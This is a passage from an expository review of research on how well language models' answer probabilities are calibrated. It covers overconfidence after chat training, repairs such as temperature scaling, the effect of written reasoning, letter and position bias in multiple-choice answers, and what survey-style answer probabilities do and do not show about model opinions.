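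Most of the models were badly overconfident. Many gave their answers more than .95 even in groups where only 60% were right. To get one figure per model, Plaut and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by probability, averaged the gaps between probability and accuracy, and then averaged over the question sets and wordings. Seven of the 15 models show the range:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
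|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | .078 | .525 |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | .384 | .642 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | .322 | .693 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | .255 | .597 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78% | .224 | .817 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | .092 | .833 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | .167 | .842 |

Falcon 7B has the lowest calibration error of the 15 models because it assigns low probabilities to nearly all its answers and most of them are wrong. Those probabilities are almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o has twice the calibration error, but a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time.

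Over all 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −.07 (p = .81), while the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was .81 (p < .001). Plaut and colleagues conclude that as chat models improve, their probabilities will get better at predicting which answers are right but won't become better calibrated. The evidence for the first prediction is strong. The second is less certain because 15 models, several of them closely related, are too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation between accuracy and calibration error. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of −.07 is compatible with a true value from about −.56 to .46.

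Calibration seems to depend on something other than ability. In the table, Llama 3.0 70B and Llama 3.1 70B are almost equally accurate, but the newer model has less than half the calibration error. The 8-billion-parameter versions show a similar difference in calibration error (.225 and .125). Meta presumably changed something in the training, and the change seems to have affected the scale of the probabilities much more than the answers.

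Lucky guesses may partly explain the link between accuracy and AUROC. If a weak model guesses on most questions, many of its right answers are lucky, and no score computed beforehand could distinguish them from its wrong guesses. A strong model has more right answers that come from knowledge. But lucky guesses can't fully explain the link, since SOLAR 10.7B gets 67% right and has an AUROC of only .597, while GPT-3.5 Turbo has nearly the same accuracy and an AUROC of .756.

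Plaut and colleagues also checked whether the ranking has any practical use. They gave a model 1 point for a right answer, took away 1 or 2 points for a wrong one, and gave 0 if it abstained. The researchers, rather than the model, decided when it abstained, by discarding every answer whose probability was below a threshold.

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 2, an answer with a chance p of being right earns p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 2/3. For a calibrated model, the right threshold would therefore be .67, and no answer key would be needed to set it. For a model that gives .95 to answers that are right 60% of the time, the right threshold is above .95. Plaut and colleagues chose the threshold by trying different values on 20 randomly chosen questions with known answers. This worked almost as well as using half of all the questions,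 and clearly better than using ten.

At this penalty, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2.5 to 27.9 points per 100 questions, and Llama 3.0 70B's rose from 35.2 to 46.5. GPT-4o gained little (59.9 to 61.4) because it had fewer wrong answers to discard. Falcon 7B gained the most, going from −111.8 to −5.7, but still scored worse than if it had never answered. So for the better models, 20 labelled questions were enough to make a miscalibrated probability useful.

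### Does chat training cause the overconfidence?

Plaut and colleagues could not compare chat models with their base models, because many base models did not answer in the required format. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for models from five developers, on exams ranging from MMLU to GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. They put three solved examples in each prompt, restricted the output to valid letters and renormalised the probabilities.

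In most of the model families, the version trained to follow instructions was worse calibrated than its base model. Many of these versions put nearly all the probability on one letter whatever the question. Mistral's models were an exception. Calibration was also worse on questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as those in GPQA, than on questions of fact.

Müller and colleagues point out that expected calibration error can be low even when a model gives every answer the same score, if that score happens to match the model's accuracy. They therefore publish the distribution of the scores alongside the error.

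Comparing released models can't show which part of the training is responsible, since developers change many things at once. Slocum and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They trained several copies of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which had already learned from example replies, on the same preference data, varying the setting that controls how widely a model spreads its answers. They measured the renormalised letter probabilities on TruthfulQA and MMLU.

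The copy trained by ordinary direct preference optimisation was clearly worse calibrated than the starting model. As the spread increased, the calibration error fell until it was below that of the starting model, with about the same accuracy. Because the copies were otherwise the same, this is good evidence for the explanation that preference training exaggerates small differences in reward, although it comes from only one small model.

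Slocum and colleagues' method has less of an advantage here than in long texts. When a reply is just a letter, training with more spread would ideally give the same result as dividing the ordinary copy's logits by a temperature after training. Slocum and colleagues say that ordinary temperature scaling works well for the next token on multiple-choice questions. Their experiment does add evidence about the cause of the overconfidence.

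The conversation format may contribute too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separates the effect of instruction training from that of the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the model's. Instruction training harms calibration by itself, and the template harms it further. The models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied the identical answer, although the apparent source has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

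### Repairs, and why they don't travel

Xiao and colleagues compare temperature scaling with calibration-aware fine-tuning. The second method trains the chat model further on exam questions, using the same penalty as in its first stage of training, so the model in effect goes back to predicting the answers in an answer key.

They chose four chat models that were notably overconfident. (Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B was too well calibrated to be a good test, so they used a version that another group had trained.) They fitted both repairs on 3,000 questions from MMLU, from a medical exam and from a science exam, and tested them on 2,000 other questions from the same three sources. They then tested them on 2,000 questions from ARC-Challenge, which neither repair had used. The calibration errors were:

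| Model | Same exams: unrepaired | Temperature | Fine-tuning | New exam: unrepaired | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | .195 | .113 | .024 | .121 | .068 | .069 |
| Vicuna 7B | .142 | .060 | .038 | .085 | .022 | .033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | .156 | .067 | .054 | .133 | .116 | .023 |
| Mistral 7B | .201 | .080 | .065 | .132 | .099 | .042 |

Fine-tuning did better than temperature scaling for all four models on the exams used for training. On the new exam, it was much better for two models, about equal for one and slightly worse for Vicuna. It also raised accuracy a little, which temperature scaling can't do. But it requires access to the model's weights, while temperature scaling needs only the probabilities.

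A more aggressive version also trains the model on the text of the questions and adds a term that pulls its confidence towards its measured accuracy. This raised the Llama model's accuracy on the same exams from 62% to 83%, but left a calibration error of .090. Its accuracy on the new exam was 80%, the same as with the lighter version, so the extra gain seems to have been specific to the exams in the training set.

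Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that models above a certain accuracy can't be perfectly calibrated. I would put less weight on this part of the paper, because they define that threshold as the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. Accuracy and calibration don't conflict mathematically, since a model that is right 83% of the time could give .83 to every answer. The conflict they observed was between the two objectives in their training procedure. When they trained on the calibration term alone, the model guessed at random, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error.

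All these repairs have more difficulty when the questions change. Ma, Schell and colleagues studied this problem in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), using mathematical problems where the model writes out its working and then a number. These answers have no option letters, so they measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the final number. Llama 3.1 8B solved 82% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and 35% of those in GSMHard, a harder set. Its average confidence was about .99 on GSM8K and .97 on GSMHard.

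A correction fitted on the easier set maps a score of .99 to roughly .82. On the harder set, this reduces the overconfidence only from about .62 to about .47. A correction fitted on the harder set maps a score near 1 to roughly .35. This makes the model underconfident by about .47 on the easier set, where it had been overconfident by only .17.

Ma and colleagues corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which can fit any curve from score to accuracy that never slopes downwards. The correction fitted on GSM8K lowered the error on GSMHard by .209, but the correction fitted on GSMHard raised the error on GSM8K by .189. Moving a correction between models could raise the error even more. One fitted to Qwen3 4B on GSM8K raised Llama's error on the same problems by .458.

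Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature worked on three different tests. A temperature can transfer this way if training has stretched all the log-odds gaps by about the same factor and the gaps are still smaller on harder questions. Dividing by that factor then restores the old differences between easy and hard questions. But if the model gives its answers nearly the same probability whether the questions are easy or hard, the temperature mostly reflects the difficulty of the questions it was fitted on, and it fails when the difficulty changes.

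If a temperature correction fitted on one set of arithmetic problems can fail on another, there is little reason to trust one fitted on an exam to show how strongly a model prefers one poem to another.

### When the model reasons first

In most of the cases discussed so far, the model chooses a letter straight away. Chatbots now often write out reasoning before they answer, which changes both where the option probability appears and what it measures.

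Researchers first have to find the letter in the model's reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to reason about ARC-Challenge questions and scored the replies with a program that read only the first character. Average accuracy seemed to fall from 80% to 14%, because the replies began with words such as "The" or "First". When they searched the same replies for the final answer, accuracy was 76%. When they added "Final answer:" after the reasoning and allowed the models only a letter, it was 81%. Answer probabilities read at the first position would be wrong for the same reason, so researchers have to read them after the reasoning.

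Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models the MMLU questions and recorded the probability of the letter each model chose. They used two prompts, one for the letter alone and one for at least three steps of reasoning followed by the letter.

Reasoning increased accuracy, and in all seven models it also increased the average probability of the chosen letter. This probability rose more when the chosen letter was wrong. It rose in nearly every subject, including some where reasoning didn't improve accuracy. In history and moral disputes, for example, accuracy hardly changed or fell, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably.

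More right answers would justify some extra confidence. To set this aside, Fu and colleagues also looked only at questions where a model chose the same letter with both prompts. On these questions its accuracy is the same by construction, so any change in the calibration error must come from the probabilities:

| Model | All questions: direct | After reasoning | Same letter both times: direct | After reasoning |
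|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .11 | .28 | .06 | .21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | .11 | .29 | .06 | .21 |
| Mistral 7B | .31 | .38 | .22 | .29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .23 | .24 | .17 | .19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | .22 | .30 | .14 | .23 |
| GPT-4o mini | .21 | .18 | .12 | .14 |
| GPT-4o | .13 | .11 | .07 | .09 |

Over all questions, the two OpenAI models were better calibrated after reasoning. Their probabilities became more exaggerated too, but reasoning appears to have corrected enough of their answers to make up for it (see the right-hand columns).

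The larger increase on wrong answers is probably partly a ceiling effect, since right answers start closer to 1 and have less room to rise. Suppose, with invented figures, that reasoning moves right answers from .90 to .99 and wrong ones from .65 to .95. The increase is .09 for right answers and .30 for wrong ones, but in log-odds the increases are about the same, 2.4 and 2.3. A similar log-odds increase for every answer could therefore produce the result. The result would still matter, because a wrong answer at .95 will pass most thresholds.

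Fu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning itself raises the probability of the chosen answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the correct option is C", the next letter is C almost regardless of how doubtful the argument was. The probability then measures how likely the letter is to follow that text rather than how likely the answer is to be correct.

The arithmetic makes the change clearer. Write q for the question and r for a piece of reasoning that the model might produce. The chance that the model ends up at A is

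P(A | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(A | q, r), with the sum running over all possible reasonings r.

Suppose a model's reasoning supports A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the model then gives the letter its reasoning supports with probability .99. The overall probability of A is .6 × .99 + .4 × .01, or about .60. But after any one piece of reasoning, the supported letter has probability .99, whether it is A or B. The model's uncertainty lies in which reasoning it happens to write, so the final letter's probability doesn't show it.

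After a model has reasoned, its choice of letter and the probability it gives that letter can still carry some information about which option is correct, as two of Fu and colleagues' examples show. In one, a model reasoned coherently to a wrong option and gave it 94%, noticeably less than the 99% or more that was usual after correct reasoning. In the other, a model was asked which of four things is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. It argued that all four were symptoms but still chose the right option, and was about ten percentage points more confident than without the reasoning. So the choice of letter doesn't always depend on the argument, and reasoning that doesn't support an answer can still raise its probability.

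In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) measured how much information the option probabilities still carry after a model has reasoned. They let nine models reason about 21,500 multiple-choice questions, added the words "So, the answer is", and renormalised the option probabilities at that point. All nine models were overconfident, with calibration errors from .121 to .415. The probabilities were also poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss answered 78% of the questions correctly, but its AUROC was .532, barely better than chance. In Plaut and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3.0 70B had the same accuracy without reasoning and an AUROC of .817. The gap is wide, but the comparison is rough because the questions and models differ.

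They also looked for phrases in the reasoning that were associated with high confidence. In a Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, confidence was higher when the text contained words like "maybe" and "perhaps", and lower when it contained "double check". To test whether the phrases cause the confidence, they told the models to avoid the five most strongly associated with it. Phi-4 mini's calibration error fell from .285 to .128 with almost no loss of accuracy.

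I don't find this convincing as a test of causation. When Ozaki and colleagues told the models to use the phrases instead, the error also fell in five of the nine models. In Phi-4 mini, it fell to .132 while accuracy dropped from 66% to 25%. Telling a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to avoid the phrases also cut its accuracy, from 62% to 25%. Both instructions may simply have disrupted the models' reasoning.

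The mathematical answers in Ma and colleagues' study show the most extreme form of the problem. Qwen3 8B, in its reasoning mode, solved 95.8% of GSM8K, 81.0% of GSMHard and 97.2% of a third set, SVAMP. The calibration errors of its final numbers were .042, .190 and .028. On each set, the accuracy and the error add up to exactly 1, as happens when a model gives practically every answer a probability of 1. The error of .028 is therefore just the share of wrong answers, although an error that low would normally count as excellent calibration.

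Ma and colleagues got lower errors by averaging the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, including the working, than by using the final number alone. This was true for each of the five models on each of the three sets. On average, the token probabilities rose over the course of a reply when the final answer was right and fell when it was wrong, so the working contains some evidence of doubt that is missing from the final number. But an average over tokens isn't an estimate of the chance of being right, though it sometimes looks like one. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSMHard, the average was still about .81, while 35% of the answers were right.

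They also found hidden doubt by keeping the reasoning fixed, switching off random parts of the network several times, and measuring how much the probabilities for the final number varied. On GSMHard, a confidence score based on this variation had an error of .152 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with .622 for the probabilities from the intact network. The method needs several extra passes and a separate setting for each model, so it is more useful as evidence of doubt that the .97 didn't reflect than as an everyday measure.

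If the doubt lies in the choice of reasoning, the natural way to measure it is to have the model reason several times and count how often it reaches each answer. Müller and colleagues generated ten responses to each of a set of science and mathematics questions and used the share that reached the same conclusion as the confidence. Of the four methods they tried on long answers, only this one gave well-calibrated scores. In the example above, it estimates the .60, whereas a single reading gives .99, but it requires generating ten responses instead of one.

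Reasoning models may differ in this respect. When Müller and colleagues measured the probabilities of the final answer letter after the reasoning, GPT-oss and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all the probability on one option. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options in their reasoning and kept their probabilities spread out, and they were calibrated about as well as their base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain the difference, but had no access to the details.

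This is hard to reconcile with the other results. Ozaki and colleagues found Qwen3 and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output overconfident, and Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3's final numbers stayed at 1. The studies used different model versions, questions and prompts, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. For now, it would be unwise to assume that a reasoning model is calibrated because of who made it.

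### How current models stand

Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, from May 2026, shows how much calibration varies even among similar models. It covers 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five sets of questions, with 500 questions for each combination of model, set and prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, the five main models had these results when they answered directly:

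| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | .085 |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | .125 |
| Phi-4 mini | 29% | .192 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | .315 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | .497 |

All five models do poorly on this exam, but the Llama model's probabilities mostly reflect its low accuracy, unlike the Gemma model's. A user who knew only that these are small, recent chat models could not have predicted that difference.

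The audit also suggests that a model's calibration may depend on the prompt, because accuracy changed with the prompt's wording. When the models classified film reviews, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of four wordings was 3 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 3B and 92 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Model size didn't reliably predict the gap. If a model's confidence stays the same while its accuracy changes this much, it can be calibrated with one prompt and badly overconfident with another.

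There is much less evidence about the strongest commercial systems, because many of their interfaces return no probabilities. Plaut and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini for this reason. GPT-4o is the newest closed model in any of these comparisons, and it is several generations old. Applying the results on open models to the newest closed ones is therefore a guess. The guess is safer for the effect of written reasoning than for any particular calibration error, because the effect follows from how language models compute the next token, while the errors seem to depend on training choices that developers don't publish.

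## Changing the options and the wording of the question

Another way to test an option's probability is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the option's wording, letter or place in the list, and see whether the probability changes. Unlike calibration, this can help show what the probability responds to. It also needs no answer key, so it works for both confidence and preferences.

### Different words for the same answer

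"PC" and "computer" can be the same answer, but a model that scores options by their full text divides its probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem. In one of its examples, a person wants to submerge himself in water and can use a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. Much of the model's probability goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, so "whirlpool bath" can score lower than an unsuitable option. In another, GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A."

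Their correction is a form of the one described earlier, which discounts text that is likely even without the question. They divide an option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt that fits the task, such as "the answer is:". In an example with invented figures, the question is what people write emails on, and the options are "PC" and "paper". The model gives "PC" only .04, because most of its probability goes to "computer", and it gives "paper" .06. After the neutral prompt, "PC" has .002 and "paper" has .03. The question made "PC" 20 times as likely and "paper" only twice as likely, so "PC" has the higher corrected score.

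Holtzman and colleagues tried this correction on 16 tests with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. For every size, it was the best method or tied for best on more than 60% of the tests. It raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33% to 58%. But it lowered accuracy on the easy half of ARC, another science exam, from 74% to 63%. Many right answers in that half are stock phrases, so discounting common text removes useful information.

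They think the correction works because it removes the competition between synonyms. To test this, they reversed some questions so that the model always scored the same text. Instead of scoring "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because", it scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". This largely removes the effect of an option's wording. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" made the option about 55 times less likely in the original form but made almost no difference in the reversed form.

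The accuracy figures fit their explanation less well. If competition were the main problem, plain scoring should do much better on the reversed questions. Over the eight models it did only 0.7 points better on average, while the correction added 2.9 points on the original questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the improvement was small because the reversed questions sound less natural. But some of the correction's gain may have come from discounting phrases that are common everywhere.

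*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper limit on the effect of this competition. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of .55 and "puddle" has .35, that leaves .10 for all other strings. Even if all of those strings meant "puddle", its total would be .45, and "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable. Competition can't change the answer when the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two.

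The tests covered six models and three sets of questions. When the prompt showed the options with letters and one solved example, every model put nearly all its probability on the listed options. For models trained to follow instructions, competition could have changed at most 5% of the answers when the prompt included the options and two solved examples.

More probability on the options did not always mean more right answers. For Flan-T5, a model trained on instructions, the two were almost perfectly correlated. For OPT 30B, a base model, the rank correlations were negative on all three sets, from −.42 to −.91. When the prompt had no solved examples, the list of options did the most to raise the probability on the options, and the question had the most effect on which option got it. A model can learn from the list what an answer looks like without getting better at finding the right one.

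The correction helped when the prompt didn't show the options, but generally hurt the strongest models when it did. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend it only for base models that score full text. They also point out that it gives an artificially low score to an option that answers many different questions, which is a problem for questions of taste. If a model prefers kindness to almost anything else, "kindness" may already be likely after the neutral prompt, and dividing by that likelihood would remove some of the preference along with the effect of the word itself.

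### The pull of letters and places

Letters stop synonyms from competing, but they bring a bias of their own. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, reordered the options in MMLU so that the right answer always had the same letter. A model that responded only to the content would score the same every time. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

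| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-trained | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA 30B scores 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo with the options in their original order, but beats it when the right answers are moved to A. The favoured letter differs from model to model, and Falcon's changed from C to D with instruction training. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among models of different sizes trained on the same data, so how often each letter appears in the training text probably can't explain the bias.

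An option's letter and its position normally go together, since A comes first. To find out which one affects the model's choice, Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, they scrambled the letters, so a list might run B, D, A, C. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model choose by content.

They measured the bias through recall. The recall for A is the share of questions with A as the right answer that the model gets right, and the standard deviation of the four recalls shows how unevenly it treats the letters. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this figure was 5.5 normally, 5.1 with scrambled letters and 1.0 without letters. A pull towards the first or last place should have largely averaged out when the letters moved around, and it should have survived when the letters disappeared. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias is the main cause, and that position bias is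 weaker and less regular. (Telling the model that the options were in random order didn't help, and having it reason first helped only a little.)

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models by moving each letter together with its option. The change in bias varied so widely between models that they couldn't rule out an effect of position. They then replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, such as a section sign and a Cyrillic letter. All the models still favoured some symbols, most were more biased than before, and the bias changed unpredictably when the symbols moved.

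Both of Zheng and colleagues' experiments also change more than intended. Scrambling the letters makes the list look odd, and it lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by more than three points. Removing the letters changes how the model has to answer, which may itself explain the drop in bias. Label bias clearly exists, but how much of the total bias it accounts for is uncertain and probably depends on the model.

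### Correcting for the order

One can correct for the pull of letters and places without knowing how much comes from each. Zheng and colleagues assume that a letter's probability is a product of two factors, one for the letter in its usual place and one for the option behind it:

P(letter) = pull of the letter × support for the option / Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so swapping two options separates the factors, as it did for the two poems. If the log-odds for A are 3.0 when option X is A and 1.0 when the two options are swapped, the premium for A is 2.0 (half the sum) and the content gap is 1.0 (half the difference). The first prompt alone gives X a probability of 95%, but a content gap of 1.0 corresponds to 73%.

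Many researchers average the probabilities instead, which gives a different result. X has .95 as A and .27 as B, for an average of .61. The stronger the pull of the letter, the closer this average gets to .5:

| Premium for A, in log-odds | X's probability as A | X's probability as B | Average of the two | Log-odds correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .73 | .73 | .73 | .73 |
| 2 | .95 | .27 | .61 | .73 |
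| 5 | .998 | .02 | .51 | .73 |

The content gap is 1.0 in every row, so the model's support for X doesn't change, but plain averaging makes the model look indifferent in the last row. Zheng and colleagues noticed that averaging made the probabilities much flatter, and they compare it to combining several experts' opinions into a more moderate one. A simpler explanation, consistent with the table, is that the average of a number near 1 and a number near 0 is always near 0.5.

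Zheng and colleagues rotate the list of four options so that each option gets each letter once. They then average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the four orders. Each letter's average includes the support for all four options, so any remaining difference between the letters is the model's bias toward the letters themselves. They measure this bias on about 5% of the questions, average it, and divide it out of the probabilities for the rest, which then need only one pass each. This usually changed answers that the model had given with low confidence, and the new answer was typically among the model's original top two.

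The correction assumes that a letter's effect on the model's answer doesn't depend on which option it labels. Two options in two orders can't test this, because they give two equations in two unknowns, and these always have a solution. Four options in four orders give 12 independent log-odds gaps for six unknowns, so the measurements can show that the assumption is wrong. A study that uses the correction could therefore report how well it fits.

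Two more versions of a two-option question would also divide the premium between letter and place. Suppose one lists the options with B before A as well, and measures these log-odds for X:

| | X has the letter A | X has the letter B |
|---|---|---|
| X comes first | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| X comes second | 2.4 | −1.0 |

The four average 1.0, the same content gap as before. Having the letter A rather than B adds 3.4, and half of that (1.7) is the letter's share of the premium. Coming first rather than second adds 0.6, and half of that (0.3) is the place's share, which makes up the rest of the premium. But lists that start with B are unnatural, so this design has the same weakness as the scrambled letters.

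In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) use a simpler correction that needs the answers to each question in only one order. They take 100 questions on which each answer is right equally often, average the log-probability of each answer token over them, and subtract each token's average from its score on all other questions. They tried it on 12 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions, questions with three numbered answers, and MMLU.

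The largest gain from the correction was for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on simple reading comprehension. The model had given one of the two answers about 91% of the time, although yes and no were right equally often. The correction brought this close to 50% and raised accuracy from 59% to 88%. On MMLU, the same model became less biased in three of the four subject areas, but its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in each.

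Contextual calibration, an older method, measures a model's bias toward each answer by giving it a question with no content, such as "N/A". In their comparison, using this method on MMLU made the Llama base model considerably more biased and lowered its accuracy by about 10 points. The model's bias toward a letter apparently differs between an empty question and a real one.

Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether a correction still works on a different dataset, model or prompt format. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Transfers between datasets succeeded 22% of the time, but those between models or prompt formats succeeded only 10% of the time. On average, a correction from another model or prompt format made the bias slightly worse.

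Zheng and colleagues were more optimistic than Bhatt and Ivanova, since their corrections carried over reasonably well between subjects. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Zheng and colleagues stayed with one model and one format of four lettered options, while Bhatt and Ivanova set a standard that is hard to meet when the original gain was small. But anyone who changes the model or the prompt should measure the pull again.

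For questions of taste, reordering the options is the better choice. Bhatt and Ivanova's method requires an answer key to choose the 100 questions, and on yes-or-no questions it could remove a real preference. If a model answers "yes" to most proposed activities because it likes most of them, subtracting its average for "yes" removes that preference along with any bias toward the word.

### Census questions and claims about opinions

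Surveys show how much these biases can matter when a question has no right answer. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions cover topics such as sex, education, health insurance and income. The researchers took the probabilities each model gave to the answer letters, rescaled them to sum to one, and compared them with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

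They measured how evenly the answers spread with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p / ln k

where p is an answer's probability and k is the number of options. H is 1 when all answers are equally likely and 0 when one answer gets everything. A split of 95 to 5 has an H of .29.

People's answers spread very differently from question to question. They divide almost evenly when people are asked their sex, but most people answer no when asked if they have given birth in the past 12 months. For any one model, the spread was about the same on both questions. The spread depended mostly on the model's size, and larger models' answers were more evenly spread.

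The models' tendency to choose the letter A explained much of this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the options in many different orders and compared A's average probability with 1/k, where k is the number of options, which is the value for a model that ignores letters. All the models deviated substantially from this value, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer chose A most of the time. Instruction training made little difference. The models still favored A when it appeared at a random place in the list, which is further evidence for label bias.

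The order of the answers alone could change which population a model seemed to represent. Reversing the usual order for the question about sex, for example, would make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women.

They then averaged each answer's probability over the different orders. For the base models, whatever their size, H was now close to 1 on every question. Instruction-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

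This weakens a common claim about whose opinions a model reflects. Suppose a model gives yes and no a probability of .5 each on a question. One group of people says yes 55% of the time, and another says yes 90% of the time. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the model is .005 away from the first group and .51 away from the second. The model appears to represent the first group about a hundred times better only because that group is nearly evenly split.

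Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in two large collections of opinion surveys. An earlier study by Shibani Santurkar and others had reported that base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and that they represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. In the surveys that study used, the groups closest to the models gave the most evenly spread answers in their categories and the poorly represented groups gave the least evenly spread ones, so the ranking reflects the groups more than the models.

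The models may still have opinions that these results do not show. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged probabilities, not log-odds, which pushes any model with a strong pull towards A to an even split, as in the table above. The small models' near-uniform answers may therefore only mean that the pull of the letter hid any preference among the answers. The larger base models give better evidence that there was no preference to find, because the pull of A was weaker in them and a preference would have been easier to see. Census questions also ask for facts about the person answering, so a model with firm views on politics could still have no reason to choose one income bracket over another.

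Given these results, researchers who treat a model's answer probabilities as its opinions need to justify doing so. The probability of an answer letter is almost useless as a measure of opinion if the options were shown in only one order. A model's resemblance to some group also means little unless its answers are closer to the group's than a uniform spread over the options would be.

### High compared with what?

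A renormalised option probability depends on which other options are in the list. In the earlier example, with A at .69 and B at .17, deleting A would raise B to .55 if the odds between the remaining options stayed the same, even though nothing about B has changed. If A was the right answer, the model would now appear to favour a wrong one.

One way to expose this is to replace the right answer with "none of the above". Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing an option with this phrase significantly reduced both the accuracy and the calibration of their base models. A model can choose an ordinary option by finding the best one, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge that every other option is wrong.

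Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, looked at this more closely, on questions from MMLU and a medical exam. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in every order of the options, so the pull of a letter can't explain what follows. They then changed the questions in several ways. Without solved examples in the prompt, the results on MMLU were:

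| Model | Accepts the right option on its own | Rejects a wrong option on its own | Chooses "none of the above" when it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 97% | 42% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 69% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 73% | 60% |

LLaMA 3 70B had chosen the right option whatever order the options were in, yet it accepted more than half of the wrong options when shown them one at a time. When the right option was missing, it chose "none of the above" less often than random guessing would. GPT-4o did much better, but when researchers replaced the right option with meaningless text and allowed it to reply that there was no answer, it still picked a wrong option in about 40% of cases.

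They conclude that models may choose the least incorrect option without regarding it as the only correct one. Some of their evidence for this is weak. For instance, they report that LLaMA 3 8B accepted wrong options almost as confidently as right ones, with average probabilities for "yes" of .163 and .164 respectively. But the .163 average includes only wrong options that the model had already accepted, and only the one with the highest probability for each question. Selecting the options this way meant that the two averages were bound to be close.

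A general tendency to answer yes could also explain much of the table. LLaMA 3 70B answered yes to 97% of the right options and 58% of the wrong ones, so it did distinguish between them. Its threshold for answering yes may just have been too low. The models that Bhatt and Ivanova tested were biased towards no on their yes-or-no questions, which suggests that such tendencies depend on the model and the prompt.

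There is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that a high probability in a list, even one that stays high in every ordering, doesn't show that the model would accept the option by itself. The same holds for preferences. A model that gives a poem about the sea .95 against a poem about a tax return may like the first or merely dislike the second. Adding a "neither" option may help distinguish these cases, though models' trouble with "none of the above" suggests that they may choose "neither" too rarely.

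### Rewording the question, and the limits of averaging

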